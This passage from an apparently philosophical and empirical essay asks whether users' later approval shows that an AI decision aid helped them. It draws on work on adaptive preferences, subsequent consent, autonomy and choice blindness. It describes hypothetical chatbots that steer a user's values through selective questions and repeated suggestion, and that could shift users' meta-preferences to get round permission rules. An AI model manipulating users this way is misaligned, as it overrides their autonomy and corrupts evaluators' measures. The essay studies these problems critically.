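Howard considers an argument based on an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. If the psychiatrist defends himself by saying that she will be glad, and she will be glad only because he treated her, he has explained what caused her approval without justifying the treatment. Howard finds this argument hasty, because all our values have causes, and schools influence children's values all the time. If the treatment led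 the patient to values that she can now defend with reasons of her own, her approval may count in the treatment's favor.

Howard thinks the father's mistake is to consider only one future. He should also ask how his son would feel with healthy legs, and the son would presumably, and reasonably, be glad of them. If the father breaks them, the son may be glad too, but this gladness is suspect. The father is deliberately taking away most of his son's options, and people who lose options often come, without noticing, to prefer the ones they have left. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. The father can't tell whether his son will truly value being a clown or will just be making the best of it. He can reach this conclusion even if he thinks clowning is the finest profession in the world.

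Howard proposes the general rule that the gladness we expect someone to feel can justify a decision if they would reasonably be glad we made it and would reasonably have regretted our not making it. The table shows how her approach works in four cases. Milo is the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

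| Decision | If it goes ahead | If it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Work on it |
| Giving a deaf baby cochlear implants | Glad | Glad | Undecided |
| Breaking the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only adapting | Glad | Leave them alone |
| Milo going to school | Regret | Regret | Undecided |

Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and Howard does not. But they agree that parents can't decide about the implants just by predicting that their child will be glad. Howard adds that this means the parents need other grounds for choosing, not that both options are equally good.

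Under her approach, Martin's and Priya's cases differ, although both reported a gain of 1.4 after taking job B. Without the aid, Priya would have taken job A out of habit. By the weights she held all along, job A is worse by 1.4, so on reflection she would have regretted it. Her gladness therefore supports the aid. Martin would also have taken job A without the aid, but he would have kept his old weights and judged himself 1.3 better off than in job B. He would have been glad either way, so his gladness doesn't support the aid. The developer shouldn't treat the small difference between 1.4 and 1.3 as support either, because Howard, like Harman, warns against comparing how glad people would be in the two futures.

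Comparable people who decided without the aid could stand in for the Martin who never used it.

Harman discusses a principle very close to Howard's rule but doesn't commit herself to it. She has shown that love can make it reasonable to be glad of the worse option. If some kind of aversion could likewise make it reasonable to regret the better option, the rule would sometimes recommend the wrong choice. She leaves open whether such aversions exist.

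Harman would trust expected gladness until we find a reason not to, whereas Howard would distrust it until we have checked the alternatives. Howard's approach seems safer for AI aids, because Harman's depends on gladness usually going along with having chosen well. That may be true of evenings spent on a paper, but we can't assume it is true of choices made with an aid that can shift its users' values.

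### Life-changing choices

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which can change what people value in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks listeners to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire, a humane one that drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. All their friends and relatives have already done it and say it's amazing. But they are judging the change as vampires, and their enthusiasm could be one of its effects.

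Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion gives no unique answer for decisions that lead to such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think looking at people's welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

Becoming a vampire takes a single decision, but people can also change gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them doesn't transform anyone, but a long series of such steps can. An AI aid that someone consults every day for a year could influence them in the same way, and an evaluator might then have no single conversation to ask them to approve or regret.

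### Asking before and after

Pettigrew wrote his paper in reply to an earlier draft by Paul and Sunstein. He illustrates their worry with a person who has no children and prefers not to have any, but who would come to love an adopted child and be very glad to be a parent. Suppose the government nudges this person into adopting. They approve afterwards, so the nudge passes the test, even though the government changed their preferences by pushing them towards something they didn't want.

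An obvious repair is to ask both before and after, and to accept the nudge only if the person would approve both times. Pettigrew argues that this fails too, and gives the case of the Unhappy Parent. This person would slightly prefer to be a parent, but values both possible lives highly. Becoming a parent would make them value their life much less, though they would think even less of life without the child. Pettigrew puts illustrative numbers on both cases:

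| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

People who don't adopt keep the values they had before. The Unhappy Parent therefore prefers parenthood at every point and would approve of the nudge before and after it. Yet they would end up valuing their life at 12 if they adopted and at 120 if they didn't. Pettigrew concludes that they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. On a questionnaire like the Decision Regret Scale, they might well report less regret after adopting, even though adopting is the worse outcome.

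The answers to both questions show only which life the person prefers at the time, so neither reveals the fall in how much they value their life as a whole. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and choosing on behalf of the whole group. For each possible life, you take the value each self in that life would place on it, multiply that value by the weight you give that self, and add up the results.

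Suppose the person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self. The Happy Parent's two possible lives then come out as:

life as a parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

child-free life: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

For the Unhappy Parent, the same weights give:

life as a parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

child-free life: ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

Pettigrew still requires a nudge to pass both before and after, but he now judges it by these weighted totals instead of the person's preferences at each moment. The Unhappy Parent's nudge fails, as he thinks it should. The Happy Parent's nudge passes with these weights, although he first treated the original test's approval of it as a mistake. He thinks the person's future happiness as a parent deserves some weight even before they want it.

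The method also gives a clear answer about Martin, if we assume that his weights for pay and free time would have stayed the same without the aid. He would then have taken job A and valued it at 6.5 throughout. With the aid he takes job B, which he values at 5.2 at first and 6.4 later. Job B's overall value can't exceed 6.4, however he weights his earlier and later selves, so it is always below job A's 6.5. Pettigrew's method therefore counts against the aid, whereas Howard's rule left the question undecided.

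### Who sets the weights

A conclusion like this depends on the numbers used. The Happy Parent's future enthusiasm is so great that the nudge passes the test before adoption if the future self gets a weight above one thirtieth. An aid could therefore pass fairly easily by making people wildly enthusiastic about what they chose, the sort of intensity Harman warned against. The sums also assume that a point means the same to the person before and after. If Ruth rates her life as 6 before she moves and 8 a year later, she may be happier, or she may just be using the scale differently.

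According to Pettigrew, the person making the choice sets the weights, within limits. That person should normally give every self some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They may give less to a future self whose values seem alien, and none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Someone who now thinks that eating meat is deeply wrong, for example, can ignore the past self who enjoyed it. This last exception could be a problem if an aid convinced Ruth that her old loyalties were shameful, because after the move she could give her earlier self no weight.

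Anyone applying the test from outside has to estimate the weights. Pettigrew suggests using what people say and how they have chosen in the past. Someone who says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become probably gives that future self little weight.

Often people haven't set any weights, because they have never thought about it. Pettigrew would then accept a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person, given the chance, would set weights that favour it both before and after. Otherwise the government would be deciding for them what to care about. He notes that some liberals define autonomy as endorsing your own aims after reflecting on them and on how you came to have them. By that definition the nudge doesn't harm the Happy Parent's autonomy, because they endorse their new aims. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge is wrong, and compares it to party political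 propaganda in schools. He objects to a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, using that power to shape their aims. The same objection could plausibly apply to the developer of a chatbot that millions of people consult about their lives.

Pettigrew also considers that people's weights change over time, since most of us favour whichever self we are at the moment. He replies that someone choosing for a group has to consider what the other members value, but doesn't have to weight the members as each of them would. This seems reasonable for changes that come after the choice, but an AI aid can change the weights while the person is still deciding.

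Suppose the Happy Parent feels so distant from their future self that they give it only one fortieth of the weight. Life as a parent then scores 11, less than the 12 for staying child-free. A chatbot asks them to picture a family dinner ten years from now, and afterwards they give that future self one twentieth of the weight. Life as a parent now scores 14, and they decide to adopt. Ruth's chatbot began in much the same way, by asking what she wanted from the next ten years.

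Pettigrew's test depends on what the person would favour before the nudge. When a cafeteria puts salads at the top of the menu, the nudge comes only seconds before the choice. Ruth, however, talked to her chatbot for three evenings, and her weights could have changed a good deal over that time. An evaluator who applies the test to an AI aid should therefore use the weights people had before they opened it. But, like Martin's old weights, those may have been mistaken, for example if the person had been neglecting their future self.

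### What later gladness can support

Combining these arguments gives four conditions for treating Ruth's yes as good evidence that the chatbot helped her. She would need to know how the job had turned out and what she had given up for it. She would have to be glad because of what made the job a good choice, such as work that suits her, and not just because of attachments she has formed since. She would also have to be someone who would have regretted staying near her parents. Finally, the developer would still have to conclude that the chatbot helped her after also counting what she cared about before she opened it, including how much weight she gave her future self.

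The developer can check some of this with a better questionnaire. But to learn whether Ruth would have regretted staying, or what she cared about beforehand, it needs evidence that she can't supply six months later.

Even if Ruth met every condition, her gladness would not be what made the chatbot's influence good. Harman holds that being glad can be a reason to believe we chose well without being what made the choice right. Howard allows some exceptions for small things. If you would be glad to have sung at karaoke night and would regret not singing, that is reason enough to sing. But the developer can't justify its chatbot telling Ruth that her worry about her parents was mostly guilt just by pointing out that she is happy now, since the clown's father could have said the same about his son. The developer would have to show that the chatbot gave Ruth good reasons to see her worry that way.

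## Telling learning from manufactured approval

Good teachers also change the standards by which their students judge them. Suppose Nadia thinks long words make an essay good, and she takes a writing course. By the end she prefers short, clear sentences. She says the course was excellent, but she is judging it by a standard she learned there. By her old standard, her essays have got worse. Nobody would conclude from this that her teacher manipulated her.

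Much education aims to change people's standards. *Constructive Alignment* points out that Aristotle wanted moral education to shape people's desires through habit, and that health campaigns try to change how people feel about smoking. If evaluators counted every change of standard against an AI aid, they would give the highest ratings to aids that didn't change their users' standards at all.

We can also check Nadia's progress by asking readers whether they now find her essays easier to follow. It is harder to check whether Ruth was right to care less about living near her parents, but we can ask how she came to care less. A process test judges a change of values by how it came about rather than by whether the person now approves.

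### Consent given afterwards

In the 1970s, philosophers studying paternalism asked a closely related question, whether people can consent to something after it has happened. *Paternalism* (Dworkin, 1971) defines the term roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for their own good. Dworkin thought parents may restrict their children, but only within a moral limit. The parents are betting that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent".

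Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on the idea. She held that consent could justify paternalism whether people gave it before or after the interference. It was enough that they were disposed to consent afterwards when asked or when given relevant information. Brainwashing could make people consent to anything, so Carter excluded consent produced that way. Her exclusion deals with brainwashing, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that suggests to Ruth that she is acting out of guilt.

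Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, objected that people keep a right until they give it up. He couldn't see how consent on Friday could remove a right that someone had violated on Monday. He also warned that an eager legislator might decide that most adults are immature and still growing, and then justify interfering with them by the approval they would give once mature. A developer who believes that its chatbot helps users grow could make the same argument.

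In 1994, Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should say about people who are grateful for a while and then, when their values change again, regret what happened. She also doubted that gratitude for a result amounts to consent to the interference that produced it.

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) replied that these objections apply equally to advance consent, since people also change their minds beforehand. Someone might refuse an operation while sober and agree to it while drunk, but we don't conclude that advance consent is worthless.

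Chwang agreed that gratitude isn't consent. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad the prankster did it and still demand money for the bag. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation.

Chwang's answer to the problem of brainwashing has two parts. If brainwashing reverses someone's opinion, the earlier opinion counts for more. But children may never have had an earlier opinion, whether they were raised in a cult or raised well. To distinguish these cases, Chwang looks at how the intervention led to the consent. Brainwashing bypasses people's reasoning. But a pedestrian who is dragged back from an unsafe bridge still has to use his own judgment to decide whether he minds.

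Ruth's case needs both parts of the answer because she had an earlier view about living near her parents, but probably none about whether her worry was guilt. Her case is also harder than the pedestrian's because the same three evenings influenced both her choice and her opinion of it, whereas dragging him off the bridge doesn't change the values by which he will judge that action.

Chwang doesn't say which routes are acceptable. He leaves the line "nebulous" and says defenders of consent will eventually have to work it out. In *Monstrous Impersonation*, Pope (2005) thinks policymakers should drop such arguments because they tend to be either incoherent or morally weak. Even the few that succeed, he says, rely on the claim that the restriction does people good. He would rather weigh the benefits directly against the loss of liberty. An evaluator who did this for Ruth would be back to expert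 scoring, where the result depends on the grader's own values.

### Whether the change went through her reasoning

Ruth's conversation could have gone two ways. In the first, the chatbot asks her when she notices the worry. She says it is mostly on Sunday evenings, after her mother has asked when she is next coming. It asks whether she would still worry if her brother lived next door to their parents. She thinks about it and says that she wouldn't, and that what she really dreads is being blamed. In the second, whenever Ruth mentions her parents, the chatbot replies that guilt is natural and returns to the subject of salary. By the third evening, she is calling her worry guilt. In both versions, she ends up with the same weights and gives the same answers to the developer's questionnaire.

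Chwang's remarks about reasoning favour the first version. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic inquiry. It describes Socratic inquiry as apparently the only general model we have for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. That seems too narrow a test, since people can come to love a city by living in it, without any argument. But it suits a chatbot, which influences people mainly by talking to them.

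Sharma and colleagues used a version of this test to classify conversations. Their definition of distorted value judgments includes cases where the AI gives confident moral verdicts and the user adopts them "without critical engagement". An evaluator can check a transcript for this without asking Ruth anything, so her new values don't affect the result.

Good teaching can look like manipulation in a transcript. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes a scoring guide for avoiding "value manipulation". An assistant loses five points for directly pressing users to abandon a value they have stated, and three for using subtle tactics to steer them away from it. The guide's examples of subtle tactics include "introducing unsolicited counterarguments", but Socrates taught in much the same way. A strict grader might take off three points for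 the question about Ruth's brother. The second version of the chatbot offers no counterarguments, so a careless grader might let it pass.

An assistant loses seven points on the same benchmark if it says nothing about a user's factual error. The scoring therefore favors assistants that correct people's facts but leave their values alone. The suggestion that Ruth feels guilt rather than love is hard to classify, because it is a factual claim about her motives, but if she accepts it she will probably give her parents less weight.

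An aid can also influence the result of this test, because it chooses which questions to ask. The first chatbot asked whether Ruth's worry was really guilt, but not whether her ambition was really vanity. She could think carefully about every question and still reach the conclusion that the selection favored. Someone reading the transcript might not notice the missing questions. Ruth might also come up with her reasons after deciding, much as the students in the experiment by Simon and colleagues changed their views about unrelated features of a job after its location had swayed their choice.

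One way to test whether someone holds a view because of the reasons for it is to see whether they reconsider when those reasons fail. Suppose Ruth finds that she misses her parents badly even in weeks when nobody has reproached her. If she came to her view because of the evidence, she should now have some doubts about the guilt theory. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats this openness to revision as part of what makes a commitment worth serving. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from helping people flourish through informed commitments that they endorse on reflection and can revise. It also warns that an AI system could pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to reconsider it. An evaluator could check for this by following users over time to see whether contrary evidence still changes their minds.

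### Whether she would reject the history

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of autonomy that depends on the person's attitude to how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out its conditions. You are autonomous with respect to a desire if you did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention. Your lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and your reflection must be at least minimally rational. The test is about the desire's history, which can be objectionable even if the desire isn't. For example, someone can love playing the piano and hate how their teacher made them learn it.

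To apply the test to Ruth, the developer could give her the transcripts and explain fully how it built the chatbot. If a recruitment agency had paid for the remarks about guilt, she would probably object, and her new ranking of work and family would fail the test. The test is therefore good at exposing influences that work only while hidden. Ruth might also object to the second version of the conversation once she saw that the chatbot had mentioned guilt eleven times before she did.

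However, Ruth would be judging the transcripts by her new standard. If she is now convinced that she was acting out of guilt, she may think the chatbot was patient with her. Christman's condition about self-reflection doesn't remove this problem, because she can reflect freely and rationally while using values she acquired six months ago.

In a later version of the test, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the trait because they couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of their life. A chatbot can influence this answer more directly, by helping to write the story. After three evenings, Ruth might see herself as a dutiful daughter who finally grew up, and taking the job would fit that story.

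The developer could reduce the problem by asking Ruth sooner. Christman's conditions refer to what people would think while the desire is developing, so the chatbot could pause on the second evening, point out that Ruth has started to talk about her parents differently, and ask whether she minds. Her standard would have changed less by then. The pause would also give her a chance to resist, which might be more useful to her than any later survey.

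The test can also be too demanding. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the objection that some political theories require more self-knowledge and reflective endorsement than most people achieve. Ruth's wish to live near her parents also has a history, and she might reject it too if she traced it to years of her mother's reproaches. An evaluator who tests only the values that changed after she used the chatbot will give her old values an advantage they may not deserve.

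### Whether she wanted to change in this way

Another test is to ask people what kinds of influence they welcome. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use "meta-preferences" for what people want their own preferences to be, and "preference-change preferences" for how people want those preferences to form. For example, Ruth might be happy to change her mind because she has learned something, but not because a chatbot kept dropping hints.

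*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, an evaluator needs to know what the person wanted as well as what caused the change. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a recipe app changed that author's taste, the author would be pleased, even though the app caused the change. Chwang hoped to find out which causal routes are acceptable, but if Ashton and Franklin are right, the answer may differ from person to person.

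This applies to reasoning too. Franklin and colleagues point out that wanting to decide under ideal conditions, like the ones Pettigrew described, is itself a meta-preference. They add that some people may feel their true preferences come out in more emotional moments. Ruth might trust what she feels at her parents' kitchen table more than anything she worked out with a chatbot.

The main advantage of this test is that the developer can apply it in advance. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences should ask for permission first. They compare this to film classifications, which warn people about content before they watch. On the first evening, Ruth could have said that she wanted hard questions about her career but no theories about her family. The second version of the chatbot clearly breaks her rule, but the first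 arguably does too, and she may have learned something from it. Rules set in advance can protect people from manipulation but also prevent them from learning things they didn't know they needed to learn.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could also get around the rules by first changing people's meta-preferences and then changing their preferences with their permission. They don't know how easy this would be, though they expect meta-preferences to be relatively stable. For instance, walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but it won't change your wish to be healthy.

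If the developer asks Ruth which kinds of influence she would welcome, and she answers before her first conversation with the chatbot, the chatbot can't have influenced her answer. But someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may have learned from it which kinds to welcome. The developer could go back to the answer that person gave a year ago, but the person may have since changed their mind for good reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

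An evaluator should therefore rely most on evidence the aid can no longer alter, such as a full transcript or a dated record of what the user wanted beforehand. It is still worth asking Ruth how she feels about the history, but an objection would be stronger evidence than approval, because she would be objecting despite any influence the chatbot had on her standard.

### The "thank you" theory

Psychiatrists sometimes treat people against their will, commonly on the grounds that the patients will later see they needed it. Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory, because patients may even be grateful that their doctors overruled them. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested the theory at two American hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, about a third of whom were there involuntarily,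 and interviewed 270 of the 433 again roughly a month after discharge. The table shows whether the 262 patients who gave usable answers both times said they needed to be in hospital.

| At admission | Later said they had needed it | Later said they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Said they did not need it (64) | 33 | 31 |
| Said they needed it (198) | 189 | 9 |

About half of those who had said they didn't need to be in hospital changed their minds, compared with 5% of the others. Overall, the share who thought they had needed it rose from 76% to 85%.

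The researchers also asked patients about how they were admitted, including who made the choice, how much control they had and how fairly people treated them. These answers hardly changed. After discharge, patients reported about as much coercion as they had at admission and felt no more positive about being admitted. Among those who had denied needing hospital, 20 of the 45 who felt coerced later changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't. Gardner and colleagues concluded that "thank you" was a somewhat misleading name, because they found little evidence that coerced patients were grateful, even those who decided they had needed treatment.

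If the researchers had asked these patients only whether they had needed hospital, they would have missed the patients' lasting objection to how they got there. The developer should likewise ask Ruth whether the job was right for her and, separately, whether she minds how the chatbot influenced her.

Asking both questions also helps to explain a change in the answers. The patients' answers didn't all become more positive after discharge, which counts against the explanation that they were simply in a better mood. Self-ratification is still possible, because treatment may have taught patients to use their doctors' idea of what it means to need hospital, even if they still resented being forced. Gardner and colleagues also suggest that some patients had always had mixed feelings and were more willing to admit it once nobody was putting pressure on them. In that case, their standard might not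 have changed.

The second question is less useful for an AI aid whose influence is hard to notice. People usually know when someone has threatened them or taken them to hospital by force, but Ruth may not remember who first mentioned guilt. Her statement that the chatbot didn't push her is more reassuring if she has just reread the conversation.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thought that later approval doesn't cancel a patient's refusal, but may show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. The strength of that evidence depends on what patients would have thought if they had never gone into hospital. Gardner and colleagues can't tell, because their study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home. Some of the 33 might have got worse at home and decided that they needed hospital after all, while others might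 have recovered there and concluded that they had been right to refuse.

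## Evidence that choices and AI advice change how people judge

Experiments can provide the comparison group that Gardner and colleagues lacked. Researchers randomly assign people to receive different advice or to be led to different choices, then compare their judgments. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference between the groups comes from the advice or the choice.

An AI aid could change Ruth's choice, so that she takes the job instead of turning it down. It could also change her opinion of this particular job, or change her standard, so that living near her parents counts for less in everything she decides. Self-ratification requires a change of standard, but most experiments record choices or opinions because those are easier to measure.

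### Liking what we chose

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. In the usual version, people rank or rate a set of items such as art prints, choose between two of them, and then rank or rate the whole set again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down, which psychologists call spreading. For decades they explained spreading by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a print with a lovely sky can ease the discomfort by liking the sky less. If this explanation is right, some of Ruth's approval of her job could come from having chosen it.

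Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the rankings would spread apart even if nobody's tastes changed. People rush or overlook things when they rank items, so a ranking measures their tastes imperfectly. Their choice is a second measure of the same tastes, so researchers who sort people by what they chose are partly sorting them by what they liked all along.

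Chen and Risen illustrate this with Jane and John, who both rank one print 7th and another 9th. Suppose Jane actually prefers the first print by three places, while John actually prefers the second by one place but misjudged it when he first ranked the prints. Jane chooses the first print, John chooses the second, and both then rank the prints accurately. Jane's chosen print goes from two places ahead to three, a spread of 1. John's goes from two places behind to one ahead, a spread of 3. On average, the chosen print gains two places on the rejected one, even though neither person has changed their mind.

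A control group that ranks the items twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem if researchers exclude people from only one group. Researchers usually excluded people in the choice group who chose the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter of the total. They couldn't exclude the same kind of people from the control group, because that group made no choices.

To test their objection, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, and the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking, in which the print they would later choose had already gained 1.75 places. The difference between the groups could easily have been chance. In a second study, 100 people knew that they would get the print they chose. The gain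 was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference was borderline (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that spreading must occur under these conditions. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be saved. The experiments don't depend on the proof. They imply that if a developer asks users to rate their options before and after a conversation with an AI aid, then sorts the users by what they chose, the chosen options will probably seem to have improved even if the aid did nothing.

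*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes how Sharot and colleagues redesigned the experiment so that participants' choices could not reveal their tastes. Participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between two that supposedly flashed up too quickly to see, though the screen showed only nonsense symbols. When told which destination they had "chosen", participants rated it higher than before, but they did not rate the "rejected" one lower. Critics replied that picking between two invisible options barely counts as a choice.

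Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no evidence that selective publication explained it. Choosing does seem to change preferences by a moderate amount, although Chen and Risen were right about the method.

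The effect can last for years. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than being told by a computer what to pick. An AI aid that recommends an option but leaves the decision to the user may therefore increase the user's later liking for that option more than one that decides for the user.

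All these studies measure how much people like the items. Someone who chooses Greece over Portugal may come to like Greece more, but that doesn't show that they now care more about beaches.

### Defending a choice they never made

Johansson and colleagues answered Chen and Risen's criticism differently, by secretly reversing people's choices. They showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about a third of these swaps, including those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed odd. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

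The participants then chose from the same pairs again, this time with no swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when it hadn't been swapped, 56.6% of the time when it had, and 43.8% of the time when they hadn't noticed the swap. At the end, they rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher if there had. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because the researchers decided at random which choices to reverse.

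In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people came to like the rejected face just because they looked at it for longer. They let some participants look at the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants picked their original favourite again 78.3% of the time, compared with about 61% in a group who had experienced a swap. The researchers conclude that preferences change because people believe they made a certain choice, whether or not they did. They suggest that people infer their own tastes from what they think they chose, much as an observer would.

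If they are right, believing that moving was her own idea could make Ruth like the new job more, even if the idea came from the chatbot. Her reasons wouldn't help the developer find out whether this had happened, because in the group's earlier studies, people explained choices they hadn't made with about as much detail, emotion and certainty as choices they had made.

Standards are closer to moral principles than to tastes in faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed 160 people in a park about either general moral principles or issues then in the Swedish news. Participants rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When they turned the page, a slip of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had agreed that protecting citizens' personal integrity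 matters more than promoting their welfare now seemed to have said the opposite.

Participants were asked to read out and explain some of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. People corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% accepted at least one, and they often argued coherently for the new position. Even for answers at the ends of the scale, 31% of reversals went unnoticed. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at spotting the reversals.

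Some participants may have trusted what was on the paper more than their memory. The experiment shows that people will argue for a principle they think they hold, but not that they will use it to judge new cases, because Hall and colleagues didn't ask them to.

Evidence about longer-lasting effects is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign to place them in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and voting intentions shifted. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no shift in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that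 they retained some of their original view. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports lasting changes from two experiments, the first with 140 people. The researchers think the changes came from participants' false beliefs about their earlier views, together with the arguments participants made up to support those beliefs.

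People's memories may change too. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment in which participants later tried to recall their original survey answers. When they had accepted an altered answer, they misremembered the original in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. When an answer had not been altered, they recalled it differently only 19% of the time. If the chatbot has given Ruth a wrong idea of what she used to care about, the developer can't correct it by asking her to remember.

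### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI system can influence people's opinions even when they haven't asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by another 500 people, and the views the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

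The survey matters because people can borrow words without adopting the view behind them. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), a study of 47 people, those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment, but that similarity alone doesn't show that they came to agree with it.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. In a later survey, their opinions had moved towards the assistant's position. According to Scientific American, participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped" when the team warned participants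 about the bias, either before or after they wrote.

This suggests that evaluators may not be able to undo an aid's influence by telling users about it. But a general warning is weaker than a full transcript, so Ruth might still object if she reread hers.

The assistants may influence people partly by changing what they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analyses 1,290 writing sessions in which an assistant was either positive or critical about social media. The positive assistant often suggested points about global connections and access to news, while the critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. The topics people wrote about also shifted. Both assistants brought up contact with friends and family, which a writer can present as a benefit of social media or as something it spoils.

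Someone who has just written three paragraphs about bullying will probably still be thinking about it when they take the survey. They may report a lower opinion of social media even though they care about bullying as much as before. The assistant has then changed their opinion but not their standard, and the opinion may recover once they think about something else. A chatbot that keeps asking Ruth about her career could affect her in the same way for an evening. It would have to change her more deeply to affect what she tells the developer six months later.

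### Moral advice from a chatbot

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested direct advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant in an online experiment one of the six, chosen at random. Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

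The advice affected people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

Krügel and colleagues then asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Many people would have reached the same view anyway, so this figure doesn't prove that they were wrong. But the researchers could also work out what each person claimed they would have thought unaided. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these claimed judgments should have been about the same whichever way the advice went. Instead, they differed with the advice, and where it came from ChatGPT, they differed at least as much as people's actual judgments did. People had therefore adopted the advice while thinking they had held that view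 all along.

They were slightly more willing to see the influence on others. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice. 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

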